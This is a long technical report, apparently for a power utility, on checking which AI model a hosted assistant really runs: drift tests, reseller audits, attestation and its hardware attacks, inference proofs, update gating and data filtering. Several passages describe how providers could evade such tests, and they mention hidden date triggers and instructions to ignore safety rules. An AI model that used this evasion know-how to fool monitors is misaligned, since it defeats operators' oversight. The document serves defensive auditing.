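The researchers tested models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and varied the share of answers that came from an altered version from zero to 100%. Averaged over those shares, the test caught the altered version 39% to 64% of the time when its weights were stored in four bits, but only 5% to 13% of the time when they were stored in eight bits. It caught hidden instructions to ignore safety rules at least 86% of the time.

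Honest hosts also differ in their settings, so a useful test has to tolerate those differences. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the rank-based test to allow for ordinary differences in temperature, instructions and number format. With 200 requests, the adjusted test failed to detect a host that secretly sent 10% of them to another model.

Their own method estimates how unlikely each answer would be from the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look very unlikely. With 200 requests, it detected a substitute supplying 10% of the answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. For each of the 26 ordinary hosted endpoints, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. But in one combination, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, and the method caught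 it at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. The method could therefore miss a host that quietly went back to an older version.

Neither method works for a closed model, because the utility cannot download the weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a reseller's answers with those from a trusted source, usually the developer's own service. It uses five questions in which the model picks from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models consistently favour some options. If a model chose blue 700 times out of 1,000 on the trusted service but only 20 times out of 50 through the reseller, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance.

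Each audit takes 250 requests, plus 5,000 for a reference that the auditor can reuse. The researchers tested all 240 ways of completely replacing one model with another among 16 current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The average p-value was about 0.005 even for the pair that was hardest to tell apart. For the four models in the cost analysis, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The utility could use the model's answers from the day it was approved as the reference, but the study did not test gradual changes to a single model.

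The table compares the methods, with Stability Monitor included. The request counts cover one check after the utility has established its baseline.

| Method | Access needed | Requests per check | Smallest change detected | Models in the controlled tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 | One training step | Five open models, up to 8 billion parameters |
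| Border inputs | First word of output, at temperature zero | 15 | One training step | Nine open models, up to 9 billion parameters |
| Rank-based test | Text and a local copy of the model | 100 | Four-bit weights, some of the time | Open models, mostly 3 to 9 billion parameters |
| API-TAIL | Text and the model's weights | 200 | 10% of answers from another model, in most cases | Two open models, 27 and 31 billion parameters |
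| Relay audit | Text and trusted reference answers | 250 | Complete replacement by a model from the same family | 16 current models, open and closed |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 | Temperature lowered from 0.7 to 0.6, after 18 checks | Small open models |

For a closed, hosted assistant, border inputs are the cheapest choice if the utility can find them. The evidence that they are sensitive to changes comes from models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the utility should first check that they raise no alarms on its own model during a period without known changes.

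### From any change to a harmful one

In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change in a model hosted by the company Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it didn't show whether the answers had become worse. In the relay audits, settings could also trigger alarms when the model hadn't changed. For example, almost every audit of an unchanged DeepSeek model failed when the requests asked for lower-case or JSON answers.

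These tests can also miss a harmful change. A filter that acts only on questions about disabling equipment will not affect the model's reply to "x". A faulty document search that returns an old switching procedure will not affect it either, because "x" gives the search nothing to look up.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that regulators should require different responses to different kinds of change. A large shift in ability or refusals would lead to a full new safety evaluation. Drift in general behaviour would require only updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter would be recorded in a public log. The utility could likewise respond to a statistical alarm by running its own task tests, and suspend the assistant only if it writes dangerous drafts in those tests.

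### Building a private set of task tests

The utility already has several hundred past incidents from its first trials. Its engineers could choose 400 of them, with the switching orders that experienced dispatchers approved. The set should include many difficult cases, such as lines with two sources of supply, false breaker signals and storms that cause several faults at once. It should also include copies of some incidents with the date changed to next year, in case a hidden behaviour depends on the date.

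One incident may have several correct orders, so a test that compares a new draft's wording with an old one would fail many correct drafts. A program could carry out each draft on a simulated copy of the network and check that it completes every safety step in the right sequence. Dispatchers would judge the explanations, which a simulation can't assess, without knowing which version of the model wrote them.

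The tests must follow the same path as real alarms, through the same account, software, document search and instructions. A test sent straight to the model would miss a fault in any of these. The engineers should run the set of tests several times on approval day to learn how much the results vary.

Suppose the approved model omits a required step in 1% of drafts, or about four in 400. The utility decides that nine or more failures in 400 drafts will count as a change.

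| True failure rate | Expected failures in 400 drafts | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unchanged) | 4 | 2% |
| 2% | 8 | 41% |
| 3% | 12 | 85% |

The test would usually catch a tripling of dangerous drafts but would miss a doubling more than half the time. Using 1,600 drafts would detect a doubling much more reliably but take four times as much work. The utility can act on a particular error without waiting for statistical proof. If a draft leaves out the earthing step in a case the model has always handled correctly, an engineer should look at it the same day.

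The utility could run the cheap statistical test every hour and the task tests after each alarm or announced update. It should also run the task tests on a fixed schedule, perhaps weekly, because some harmful changes will not trigger the statistical alarm. It needs to keep the test cases private so they do not end up in a model's training data. It also needs to make sure its contract allows the tests, since some providers' terms restrict benchmarking.

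### How many requests reveal a rare intervention

These methods look for a change that affects many answers. A provider might instead alter a few. If an intervention affects a share p of requests at random, the chance that n requests all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of encountering at least one case, the utility needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If an intervention affects 10% of requests, the utility needs to send about 30 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered answer. If it affects 0.03%, Anthropic's estimate for Fable 5's hidden safeguards, the utility needs about 10,000. An assistant that handles 40 batches of alarms a day would take 250 days to send that many. At that rate, an audit of 200 requests, like those in Mei and colleagues' main results, would have a 94% chance of finding no altered answers.

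Even 10,000 is optimistic, because the formula assumes that every request is equally likely to be affected. Anthropic expected its intervention to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If the utility is not among them, it could send a million ordinary requests without detecting the change. An outside auditor would need to test through the accounts of about 3,000 randomly chosen organisations to have a 95% chance of including an affected one.

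When a change is concentrated in one topic, a tester who guesses the topic can detect it with fewer questions. Suppose a hidden safeguard weakens 30% of answers about relay software, and one in 1,000 of the utility's requests is about that topic. The overall share is again 0.03%, so random sampling needs 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of triggering the safeguard at least once. Nine questions about relay software would give the same chance. If the utility didn't know which of 500 topics to suspect, it could ask nine questions on each, or 4,500 in total, but it would still miss a trigger outside its list.

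The formula also counts only the requests needed to receive an altered answer, which the utility must then recognise. A refusal is easy to recognise, but a hidden safeguard weakens an answer without any visible sign. If an engineer recognised only one weakened answer in ten, the number of requests needed would rise from 10,000 to about 100,000.

Ordinary mistakes also make an intervention harder to recognize. If 1% of drafts are bad anyway, 10,000 requests will produce about 100 bad drafts, give or take 10 by chance, so three more caused by an intervention would not stand out. To detect that rise from 1% to 1.03%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the change, the utility would need about 1.2 million drafts. At 40 a day, this would take more than 80 years.

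### When the provider recognises the test

A provider can easily spot an account that sends the letter "x" every hour. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider that wanted to hide an update could keep the old model available and route only those test requests to it. They point out that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that discovery would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

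Providers can also make testing harder without intending to deceive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter. This blocked one-token tests there, although OpenAI's own API still allowed them.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe a more thorough form of evasion, in which a provider tunes the new version to give the old answers to the questions it expects from testers. Sending more questions of the same kind would then not reveal the change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or giving qualified outsiders non-public questions, but accept that this only reduces the problem.

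Some tests are harder to recognise than others. Zhu and colleagues use questions from real conversations and ask each one only once. They have not tried the method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Miao and colleagues use five questions and leave to future research the problem of resellers that recognise them.

The utility has an advantage over most testers because its past incidents look like its real work. It could mix a few into each day's alarms, sent from the same account and in the same format. A provider that had stored the original alarms might recognise exact repeats, so engineers should change the times, substation names and breaker numbers consistently throughout each case. They should also choose different cases each week from a larger collection. The utility's own software must mark the test drafts and keep them off the dispatchers' screens, because a realistic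 switching order for an invented fault could send a crew to the wrong line.

Most providers have little reason to deceive a utility this elaborately, and these tests still help detect accidental faults and careless updates. But Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that questioning a model cannot prove its identity if the provider can identify the tests and has prepared for them. Attestation by the hardware that runs the model would be a stronger check.

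## How software and hardware can prove which model is running

An operator can check a model's files and the hardware that runs it instead of questioning the model. For the utility, a complete chain of checks would show that the program on the server came from the file its engineers approved, and that this program produced the draft on the dispatcher's screen.

### From a file to a public record

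A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method gives 256 bits, which engineers write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, while a change to one of a model's billions of numbers gives a completely different one. The chance that an altered file matches by accident is about

1 / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷⁷

and nobody has published a practical way to produce a match on purpose. If the utility runs the model itself, its engineers can record the hash on approval day and recalculate it before every start. The hash does not tell them who made the file or whether its switching orders are any good.

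Replicate's deployment fingerprints are hashes of this kind, and it keeps old versions available under them. A tester can record the hash with a safety result and request the same version a year later. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other 15 companies they examined, and they take Replicate's system as proof that providers could tie a published evaluation to the model they serve. However, customers cannot calculate the hash from a model's answers, so they still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

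A *digital signature* shows who issued a file. The provider signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This stops an attacker who swaps the file on a download site, as long as the utility's software rejects files without a valid signature. The protection fails if someone steals the secret key or alters the file before the provider signs it, as the SolarWinds intruders did.

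Signature methods also become outdated. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency told operators of classified and military networks to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the guidance contains no claim that anyone has broken these methods. A presidential order gives organisations until 2031 to move the signatures on their most important systems to methods that resist quantum computers. The utility may keep its control equipment after 2031, so it should buy systems whose signature method its engineers can replace.

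The Update Framework, an open specification for software updates, limits the damage from a stolen key by dividing the work among several:

- Root keys, which the provider keeps offline, name the other valid keys and can replace a stolen one.
- Targets keys sign the list of approved files and their hashes.
- A snapshot key signs a record of which lists belong together, so that an attacker cannot mix old and new ones.
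- A timestamp key signs a short-lived notice of the latest snapshot. If the notice expires without a replacement, the utility knows that someone may be withholding updates.

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to be online. A thief with only that key could delay new versions for a while but could not add a file. The provider can also require several signatures for the more sensitive lists. Suppose it has three targets keys, every list needs two of them, and each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

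3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. The extra keys are no help if their holders all sign the same corrupted file, or if the provider itself wants to send the utility a special version.

A *transparency log* is a public list of hashes that the provider can add to but cannot edit without being detected. The utility's software rejects any model whose hash is not in the log. To give the utility its own version, the provider would have to publish an extra hash, which anyone could see and question.

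The log combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. Changing an old entry would change the root. To prove that a version is in a log of about a million entries, the provider needs to send only 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A dishonest provider might show one log to the utility and another to everyone else. The utility can catch this by comparing root hashes with other customers or by accepting only roots that independent witnesses have signed.

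Outsiders would still see only the hash of a closed model and could not tell how two versions differed. A provider that released dozens of variants every week could hide a special one among them.

### How a server proves what it has loaded

A customer of a hosted model never receives the model file, so it needs evidence from the server of which model is running. Attestation provides this evidence using a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a processor feature that protects a program's memory even from the computer's administrator. Companies sell this protection as confidential computing.

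NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the provider supplies a virtual machine, which is a self-contained software computer, and a set of encrypted weights. The machine can run in a cloud company's data centre or on the utility's servers. If the utility makes its own check before sending any alarms, the process has four steps:

1. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. That software can then check the hash of the much larger weight files.
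2. **Signed report.** The utility sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The processor signs a report containing this number and the measurement, using a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The graphics chip that runs the model produces a report of its own.
3. **The operator's check.** The utility verifies both signatures and compares the measurement with the value it approved. It also checks that the chips have current security updates.
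4. **Release of the key.** If the reports pass, a key-release service sends the virtual machine the key that decrypts the weights. The utility encrypts its alarms so that only this virtual machine can read them.

The measurement is a hash of the software at launch, so it stays the same if the approved program downloads new settings an hour later. The utility would need a program that rejects outside settings or reports each one it accepts.

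Attestation can also give the provider a new way to withdraw the model. If the provider runs the key-release service, it can refuse the key the next time the server restarts, much as it could refuse to renew an online licence. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists dangers that the design does not address, including a malicious virtual machine from the model provider, an application that logs prompts, and a compromised administrator of the key-release service. An attestation report can be valid even when the program it identifies is malicious, so someone has to read the program's code.

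Some companies are making this possible. Cohere launched an attested version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that a separate Intel service checks the evidence, so customers don't have to rely on Cohere's own check. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, and Anthropic has published a design with the security firm Pattern Labs.

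*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how public logs could support such services. Anyone could compare the hardware's signed reports with fingerprints of the published source code, and the log would keep the reports so an auditor could check months later what ran on a given day. After a bad switching order, the utility could check the log to see whether the provider had changed the software that night.

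The protection does not always keep data safe. The researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI hosts and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter then disconnected three hosts. Miller reports that they apparently included Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. The cause of the leak is unclear, so the leak does not show that someone broke the hardware. Other schemes are at an earlier stage. One new open standard ties model weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

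### The cost in speed

Encryption slows a model only slightly if engineers configure the system well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models with protection on and off, on one server with Intel processors and eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their throughput. A model with 229 billion parameters running on four of the chips lost about 1.5%.

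Standard software lost 30% to 40% of its speed with protection on, mainly because each command to a graphics chip takes about 12 millionths of a second longer when it crosses an encrypted channel. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands reduced the penalty to 4%.

Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor of confidential computing, but independent results are similar. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured a performance loss of 4% to 8% on NVIDIA's older H100 chips, and the loss shrank with larger workloads. For the utility, a 5% slowdown would add half a second to a ten-second draft. During a storm, the time attestation adds to a restart could matter more, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure it.

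### Forged reports

Chip makers achieved this speed partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Since 2025, researchers have demonstrated three cheap devices that plug in between a server's memory modules and their slots:

- Battering RAM secretly redirects memory addresses on servers with DDR4 memory. The Hacker News (2025) puts its cost at less than $50.
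- TEE.fail observes the traffic of newer DDR5 memory and costs under $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used it to extract an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine. They could then sign reports for programs with no protection at all, and passed NVIDIA's check with a report from a different computer.
- DDRop costs $159 in parts and makes DDR5 memory discard new data, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used it to give a virtual machine of their own the measurement of a trusted one. Intel's system then signed a valid report for it.

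The first two attacks exploit the same weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an attacker can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. DDRop exploits a different weakness, which is that the processor can verify that data is encrypted but not that it is recent. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no countermeasures for its chips, because the company treats physical attacks as outside the technology's scope.

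Other attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents another attack on AMD's technology, in which whoever controls the host computer can forge valid reports.

An attacker may also divert the connection while leaving the report genuine. The utility would then check a legitimate server but send its encrypted alarms to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of binding a report to a connection, and none prevented this attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

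The value of an attestation report therefore depends on who can open the server's case. In a hosted service, that is the provider or its data-centre company, whose honesty the utility is trying to check. Attestation still restricts an ordinary administrator who works remotely and cannot exploit the software flaws. It gives much weaker assurance against a company that owns the building or a government that can compel access to it. If the server is in the utility's own locked room, the utility can trust the report more, but the provider has to worry about someone extracting the model's weights.

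Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors in known secure locations. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for the machine as well. Both defences make physical attacks harder, but the utility then has to trust whoever inspects the site.

### Checking an answer against the weights

A customer can also check the calculation. The simplest way is to run the same model on the same prompt and compare the answers, but rounding differences can make the same model give different answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, although it was set to always choose the most likely word.

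Their own method, Token-DiFR, controls the deliberate randomness and measures what is left. The model gives each possible token i a raw score ℓᵢ. The software adds random noise gᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

sᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

A number called a *seed* determines the noise, so two computers with the same seed add the same noise. The checker feeds the provider's whole answer through a trusted copy of the model and calculates the totals for every position. Where the copy would have picked a different token, the checker records the gap between the two tokens' totals.

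Suppose the provider's draft names breaker 14. On the utility's copy, breaker 12 has a total of 5.20 and breaker 14 has 5.18. A gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 3 would probably mean the provider used different weights, instructions or settings.

In the experiments, over 98% of tokens from honest servers matched exactly. With false alarms limited to 1%, the method distinguished four-bit weights from the originals almost perfectly after 300 tokens, roughly the length of one switching order. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the method also detected a simulated fault that made the software ignore the model's scores for 1% of tokens. A provider could use this test internally to catch serving bugs like those that affected Claude in 2025.

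The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters. When honest servers used different types of chip, the method could not reliably detect a rise in that model's temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. For the most sensitive checks, the provider would therefore need to disclose its hardware as well as the seed and the full prompt. The checker also needs the model's weights, so the utility could check an open-weight model itself but would need an auditor with access to the weights to check a closed one.

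*Compact fingerprints* need much less text. As the model runs, the provider compresses its activations, often more than 4,000 numbers per token, into perhaps eight numbers and sends them with the answer. The checker does the same with a trusted copy of the model and measures the distance between the two results. This method, Activation-DiFR, detected four-bit weights from two tokens. It sends 25% to 75% less data than an earlier fingerprint, *TOPLOC* (2025), which was also meant to expose undisclosed system prompts.

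A fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could write any answer, run it through the genuine model and send the resulting fingerprint. For example, the provider could write a switching order that omitted the earthing step, and the fingerprint would still match. Token-DiFR would catch the substitution more easily because the shared seed leaves very few acceptable choices for each word.

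*Zero-knowledge proofs* offer the strongest evidence of which closed model is running. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that those weights produced the answer, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights. The customer can check the proof without the weights or special hardware.

These proofs used to be far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that would have needed about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve, which it describes in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the prototype proves 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters.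 At that rate, 2,000 tokens take about 18 seconds.

FlashProve still makes inference 70 to 95 times as expensive, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. That would be hard to justify for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but the utility sends only 40 batches of alarms a day. If each batch and its draft came to 3,000 tokens, and the published rate applied to all of them, one chip could prove each batch in 27 seconds and the whole day's work in about 18 minutes. The dispatcher could review each draft while the chip generated its proof.

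Cheaper methods prove only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks a path through the network, and its commitment takes 5.8 thousandths of a second. An older full proof of a model with 7 billion parameters took 388 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides the work of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 pieces and proves five of them. If the provider falsified one piece and the five were a random choice, the chance of catching it would be

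5 / 163 ≈ 3%

for each answer. The recorded run took 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent recalculating the model's work in whole numbers. The customer could then check the result in 46 seconds.

### What the proof has to cover

All these methods establish a model's identity, not its safety. If a model has a hidden trigger, its hash doesn't change when the trigger appears. Attestation would still confirm that the approved model was running, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the model had written any dangerous order that resulted. The utility still has to test the model before approving its hash.

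The proof also has to cover more than the weights. A provider could add an instruction that makes a draft vaguer and still truthfully prove that the approved weights produced the draft. It could also hide a safeguard in the software before approval, so the hash would still match. To rule this out, an auditor would have to read the code and the rules for using it.

The utility could ask for a signed list with a separate hash for each part of the assistant:

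| Part | What the list should identify | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every weight file, including small add-ons | Harmful behaviour from training |
| Instructions | The system prompt and any text the provider may add | An approved instruction that suits some faults badly |
| Classifiers | Each filter and the score at which it intervenes | A false alarm during an emergency |
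| Routing | Every model that may answer, and the rule for choosing one | A fallback model that drafts worse orders |
| Document search | The software and the collection of switching procedures | A procedure that is out of date |
| Serving software | The program, its settings, the number format and the type of chip | A bug that was present on approval day |

Each reply would need evidence that it came from a system on this list. Otherwise, the provider could show the utility a correctly attested server and then send its alarms to a different one. The utility's software should mark any draft without valid evidence, so that the dispatcher knows to write the order by hand.

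Separate hashes would also save engineers work after a change. If only the classifier's hash was different, they could start by testing the alarms most likely to trigger a filter, but if the weights had changed, they would have to repeat the full set of task tests.

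## How operators can control updates, outgoing data and loss of service

Even when a new model version arrives with a valid hash, the utility has to decide when that version may draft live switching orders. It also has to limit the data each request sends outside the utility and keep the control room working if the model stops responding.

Official advice on these controls is mostly voluntary. CISA imposes no requirements on operators who use AI. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, sets out goals rather than minimum requirements.

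### One update through the gate

Suppose the provider announces a new version. An engineer opens a change record listing what the provider altered and which tests the utility will run. The utility then quarantines the new version. If the utility runs the model itself, it keeps the new files on a separate server, where engineers check their signature. If the provider hosts the model, the utility's software stays pinned to the old snapshot.

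Over the next three days, engineers test the new version on the utility's private set of past incidents. CISA recommends testing first on purpose-built equipment, then on realistic systems outside live service, and only then in production. For the assistant, the second stage could use the dispatchers' training simulator.

Next, the old and new versions run in parallel for two weeks. Both receive every live batch of alarms, but dispatchers see only the old version's drafts. A program carries out both drafts on a simulated network and sends an engineer any pair with different results. At 40 batches a day, the trial covers 560. If 0.54% of the new version's drafts were dangerous, the trial would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one. The engineers would learn little about storms from two calm weeks, though, so they might extend the trial until it includes a serious fault.

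The utility then releases the new version to one of its four desks for a week, and only for planned maintenance, when dispatchers have time to check every step. If the desks share the work equally, a hidden fault could affect at most 70 drafts instead of 280.

The engineer who ran the tests and the control-room manager must both approve the new version before the other desks switch to it. The software should require each approval from a separate account, so that a careless or bribed employee, or someone who hacks one account, cannot release a version alone. This follows NCSC's general recommendation for control networks that no single person or system should have complete control of a critical function.

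The utility keeps the old version ready for a *rollback*, a return to the previous state. It must also keep the old instructions, settings and document collection, because the old weights may work badly with new instructions. Managers should decide beforehand what triggers a rollback, for instance two drafts in one day that omit a safety step. Every draft should carry the identifier of the version that wrote it, so that after a rollback staff can find the orders the faulty version drafted and stop any that crews have not yet carried out.

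| Step | Hosted model | On-site copy |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Only if the provider announces the change | Yes, if the software accepts no remote settings |
| Quarantine | For model versions the utility can pin, but not for filters, added instructions or serving software | Yes |
| Task tests | Before release, if the provider offers both versions at once | Yes |
| Parallel running | Yes, at about twice the cost and with twice the outgoing data | Yes, with enough spare computing capacity |
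| Limited release | Yes, because the utility's software picks the version for each desk | Yes |
| Approval by two people | Only for changes that the utility can hold back | Yes |
| Rollback | Until the provider retires the old snapshot | As long as the utility keeps the files and a valid licence |

A utility that uses a hosted model can therefore put new weights through most of the gate's checks. A new filter goes straight into service, so the utility can only look for its effects afterwards.

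US grid operators may have to keep some models on site anyway. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide deck from a US national laboratory, states that the industry's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards do not currently allow cloud services. The utility would need to check whether this restriction applies to an advisory assistant on its office network.

In March 2026 FERC, the federal energy regulator, approved 11 updated CIP standards that support running several virtual machines on one computer. This could make it easier to keep two versions of a model side by side. The standards take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

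### Whether to hold or apply an update

The full gate takes more than three weeks, which is too long if the new version repairs a dangerous fault. An organisation can install an update at once, wait and test it, or skip it, as *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) sets out. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, wrote a formula for choosing between the first two. As other users try a patch, an administrator can be more confident that it is sound. Meanwhile, attackers become more likely to exploit the flaw it fixes. The administrator should install the patch as soon as

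p(bad patch) × cost of recovery + cost of installing ≤ p(breach) × cost of a breach

The utility can use a simpler version that leaves out the cost of installing. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1% of updates are harmful, three days of tests catch 80% of the harmful ones, and a harmful update in service costs 100 units. Holding the update for those tests saves an average of

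0.01 × 0.80 × 100 = 0.8 units

The old version stays exposed during the delay. If attackers have a 0.1% chance each day of exploiting a flaw in it, and an attack would also cost 100 units, the delay costs

3 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.3 units

so the utility should hold the update. If the daily chance rises to 1%, perhaps because someone has published a working attack, the delay costs 3 units and the update should go in at once. The two choices are equal at a daily chance of about 0.27%.

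The same method helps operators choose how long to delay an update. Suppose one day of testing catches half of the harmful updates and ten days catch 90%. The table gives the average gain, in units, compared with installing immediately.

| Daily chance of an exploit | Hold 1 day | Hold 3 days | Hold 10 days | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +0.49 | +0.77 | +0.80 | Hold 10 days |
| 0.1% | +0.40 | +0.50 | −0.10 | Hold 3 days |
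| 1% | −0.50 | −2.20 | −9.10 | Apply at once |

Beattie and colleagues considered only services that an organisation must keep running, but the utility can also switch the assistant off while it tests the update, because dispatchers can write orders by hand. If manual work causes a loss of 0.2 units a day, three days cause a loss of 0.6, and the tests still prevent a loss of 0.8. At a 1% daily chance of attack, switching the assistant off during testing is slightly better than installing the update at once. During a storm, manual work might cause a loss of 1 unit a day, and installing at once would again be better.

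The share of model updates that cause harm is unknown. For ordinary software, Beattie and colleagues found that vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of 112 security patches (18%), although some of the 20 may have caused little damage. Half of the problems took more than 17 days to discover. The researchers suggested installing patches 10 or 30 days after release.

Attackers now leave defenders less time to fix vulnerabilities. In June 2026, CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix within three days any vulnerability that meets all four of the order's risk criteria, CyberScoop reports. The order binds only agencies, but CISA "strongly encourages" others to do the same, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Britain's NCSC expects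 AI to uncover large numbers of hidden flaws in quick succession. The agency therefore wants organisations to "update by default", automatically where possible, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*.

This advice concerns security flaws in software. New weights often don't fix such flaws, so the utility risks little by holding them for a month. The client program and the serving software are ordinary software, and the utility may need to install their security fixes within days. It can install those fixes while holding the weights only if the provider delivers the two separately. When new weights correct a dangerous recurring error, such as omitting the earthing step, each day of delay carries the risk that a dispatcher will fail to notice the omission. The utility can estimate that risk from its own records.

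Some software developers delay updates mainly so that others find problems first. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to the outside code a project relies on. In the ten months after Dependabot introduced an optional waiting period, 135 projects adopted it. Of the general delays still in place at the end of that period, 64% lasted seven days. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases with a known reason. In March 2026, for instance, attackers used a hijacked account to publish versions of the package axios that installed a remote-control program.

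A waiting period works only if someone else installs the update first and notices the fault. Beattie and colleagues noted that the delays they suggested would be much less effective if everyone followed them. Other customers are also unlikely to notice a fault that affects switching orders, because few of them write any. Utilities that use the same model could take turns testing new versions first and share the results.

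Skipping routine updates can also be reasonable. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) found that organisations that update only after a vulnerability becomes public run about the same risk of compromise as those that delay every update for testing, and they avoid a lot of work. The utility could likewise skip a model version that does not improve its drafts. But when the provider retires the old snapshot, the utility may have to move up several versions at once, which would make it harder for its engineers to trace a new fault to its cause.

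### Filtering what leaves the utility

The update gate does not limit the data in each request. NCSC recommends copying plant data through a one-way link to a buffer network between the control and office networks, so that office systems read the copy and never contact the control network. The utility could place a *filtering gateway* there to prepare each request to the assistant:

1. The gateway accepts only approved fields, such as the alarm type, time and equipment, and rejects everything else.
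2. It replaces real names with codes, so that a substation becomes S17 and a breaker B4. The table that links codes to names stays inside the utility.
3. It removes crew names and telephone numbers, and cuts the network diagram down to the lines around the fault.
4. It sends the request to one approved address and records what left and which account sent it.
5. When the draft returns, the gateway restores the real names.

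CISA recommends inspecting prompts and outputs for sensitive data, and logging outgoing data by device and account. It considers network diagrams especially valuable to attackers because they stay useful for a long time, unlike most voltage readings. NCSC adds that a filter should decode any content encoded inside a field, since a harmless-looking string may conceal other content.

Codes hide the names in a request but not how the equipment is connected. Someone with a month of requests could compare the connections with a public map of power lines to try to identify the equipment. Changing the codes every day would reduce the number of batches that share a set of codes from 1,200 to 40. However, an error in the code table could change breaker 14 to breaker 12 in an otherwise correct draft. The gateway therefore needs the same change control as the model, and the task tests must run through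 it.

The gateway also does not hide how busy the control room is. To disguise a jump from two requests an hour to 60, the utility would have to send 60 every hour, adding dummy requests in quiet periods. That is 1,440 requests a day, 36 times the normal 40, so an on-site copy of the model might be cheaper.

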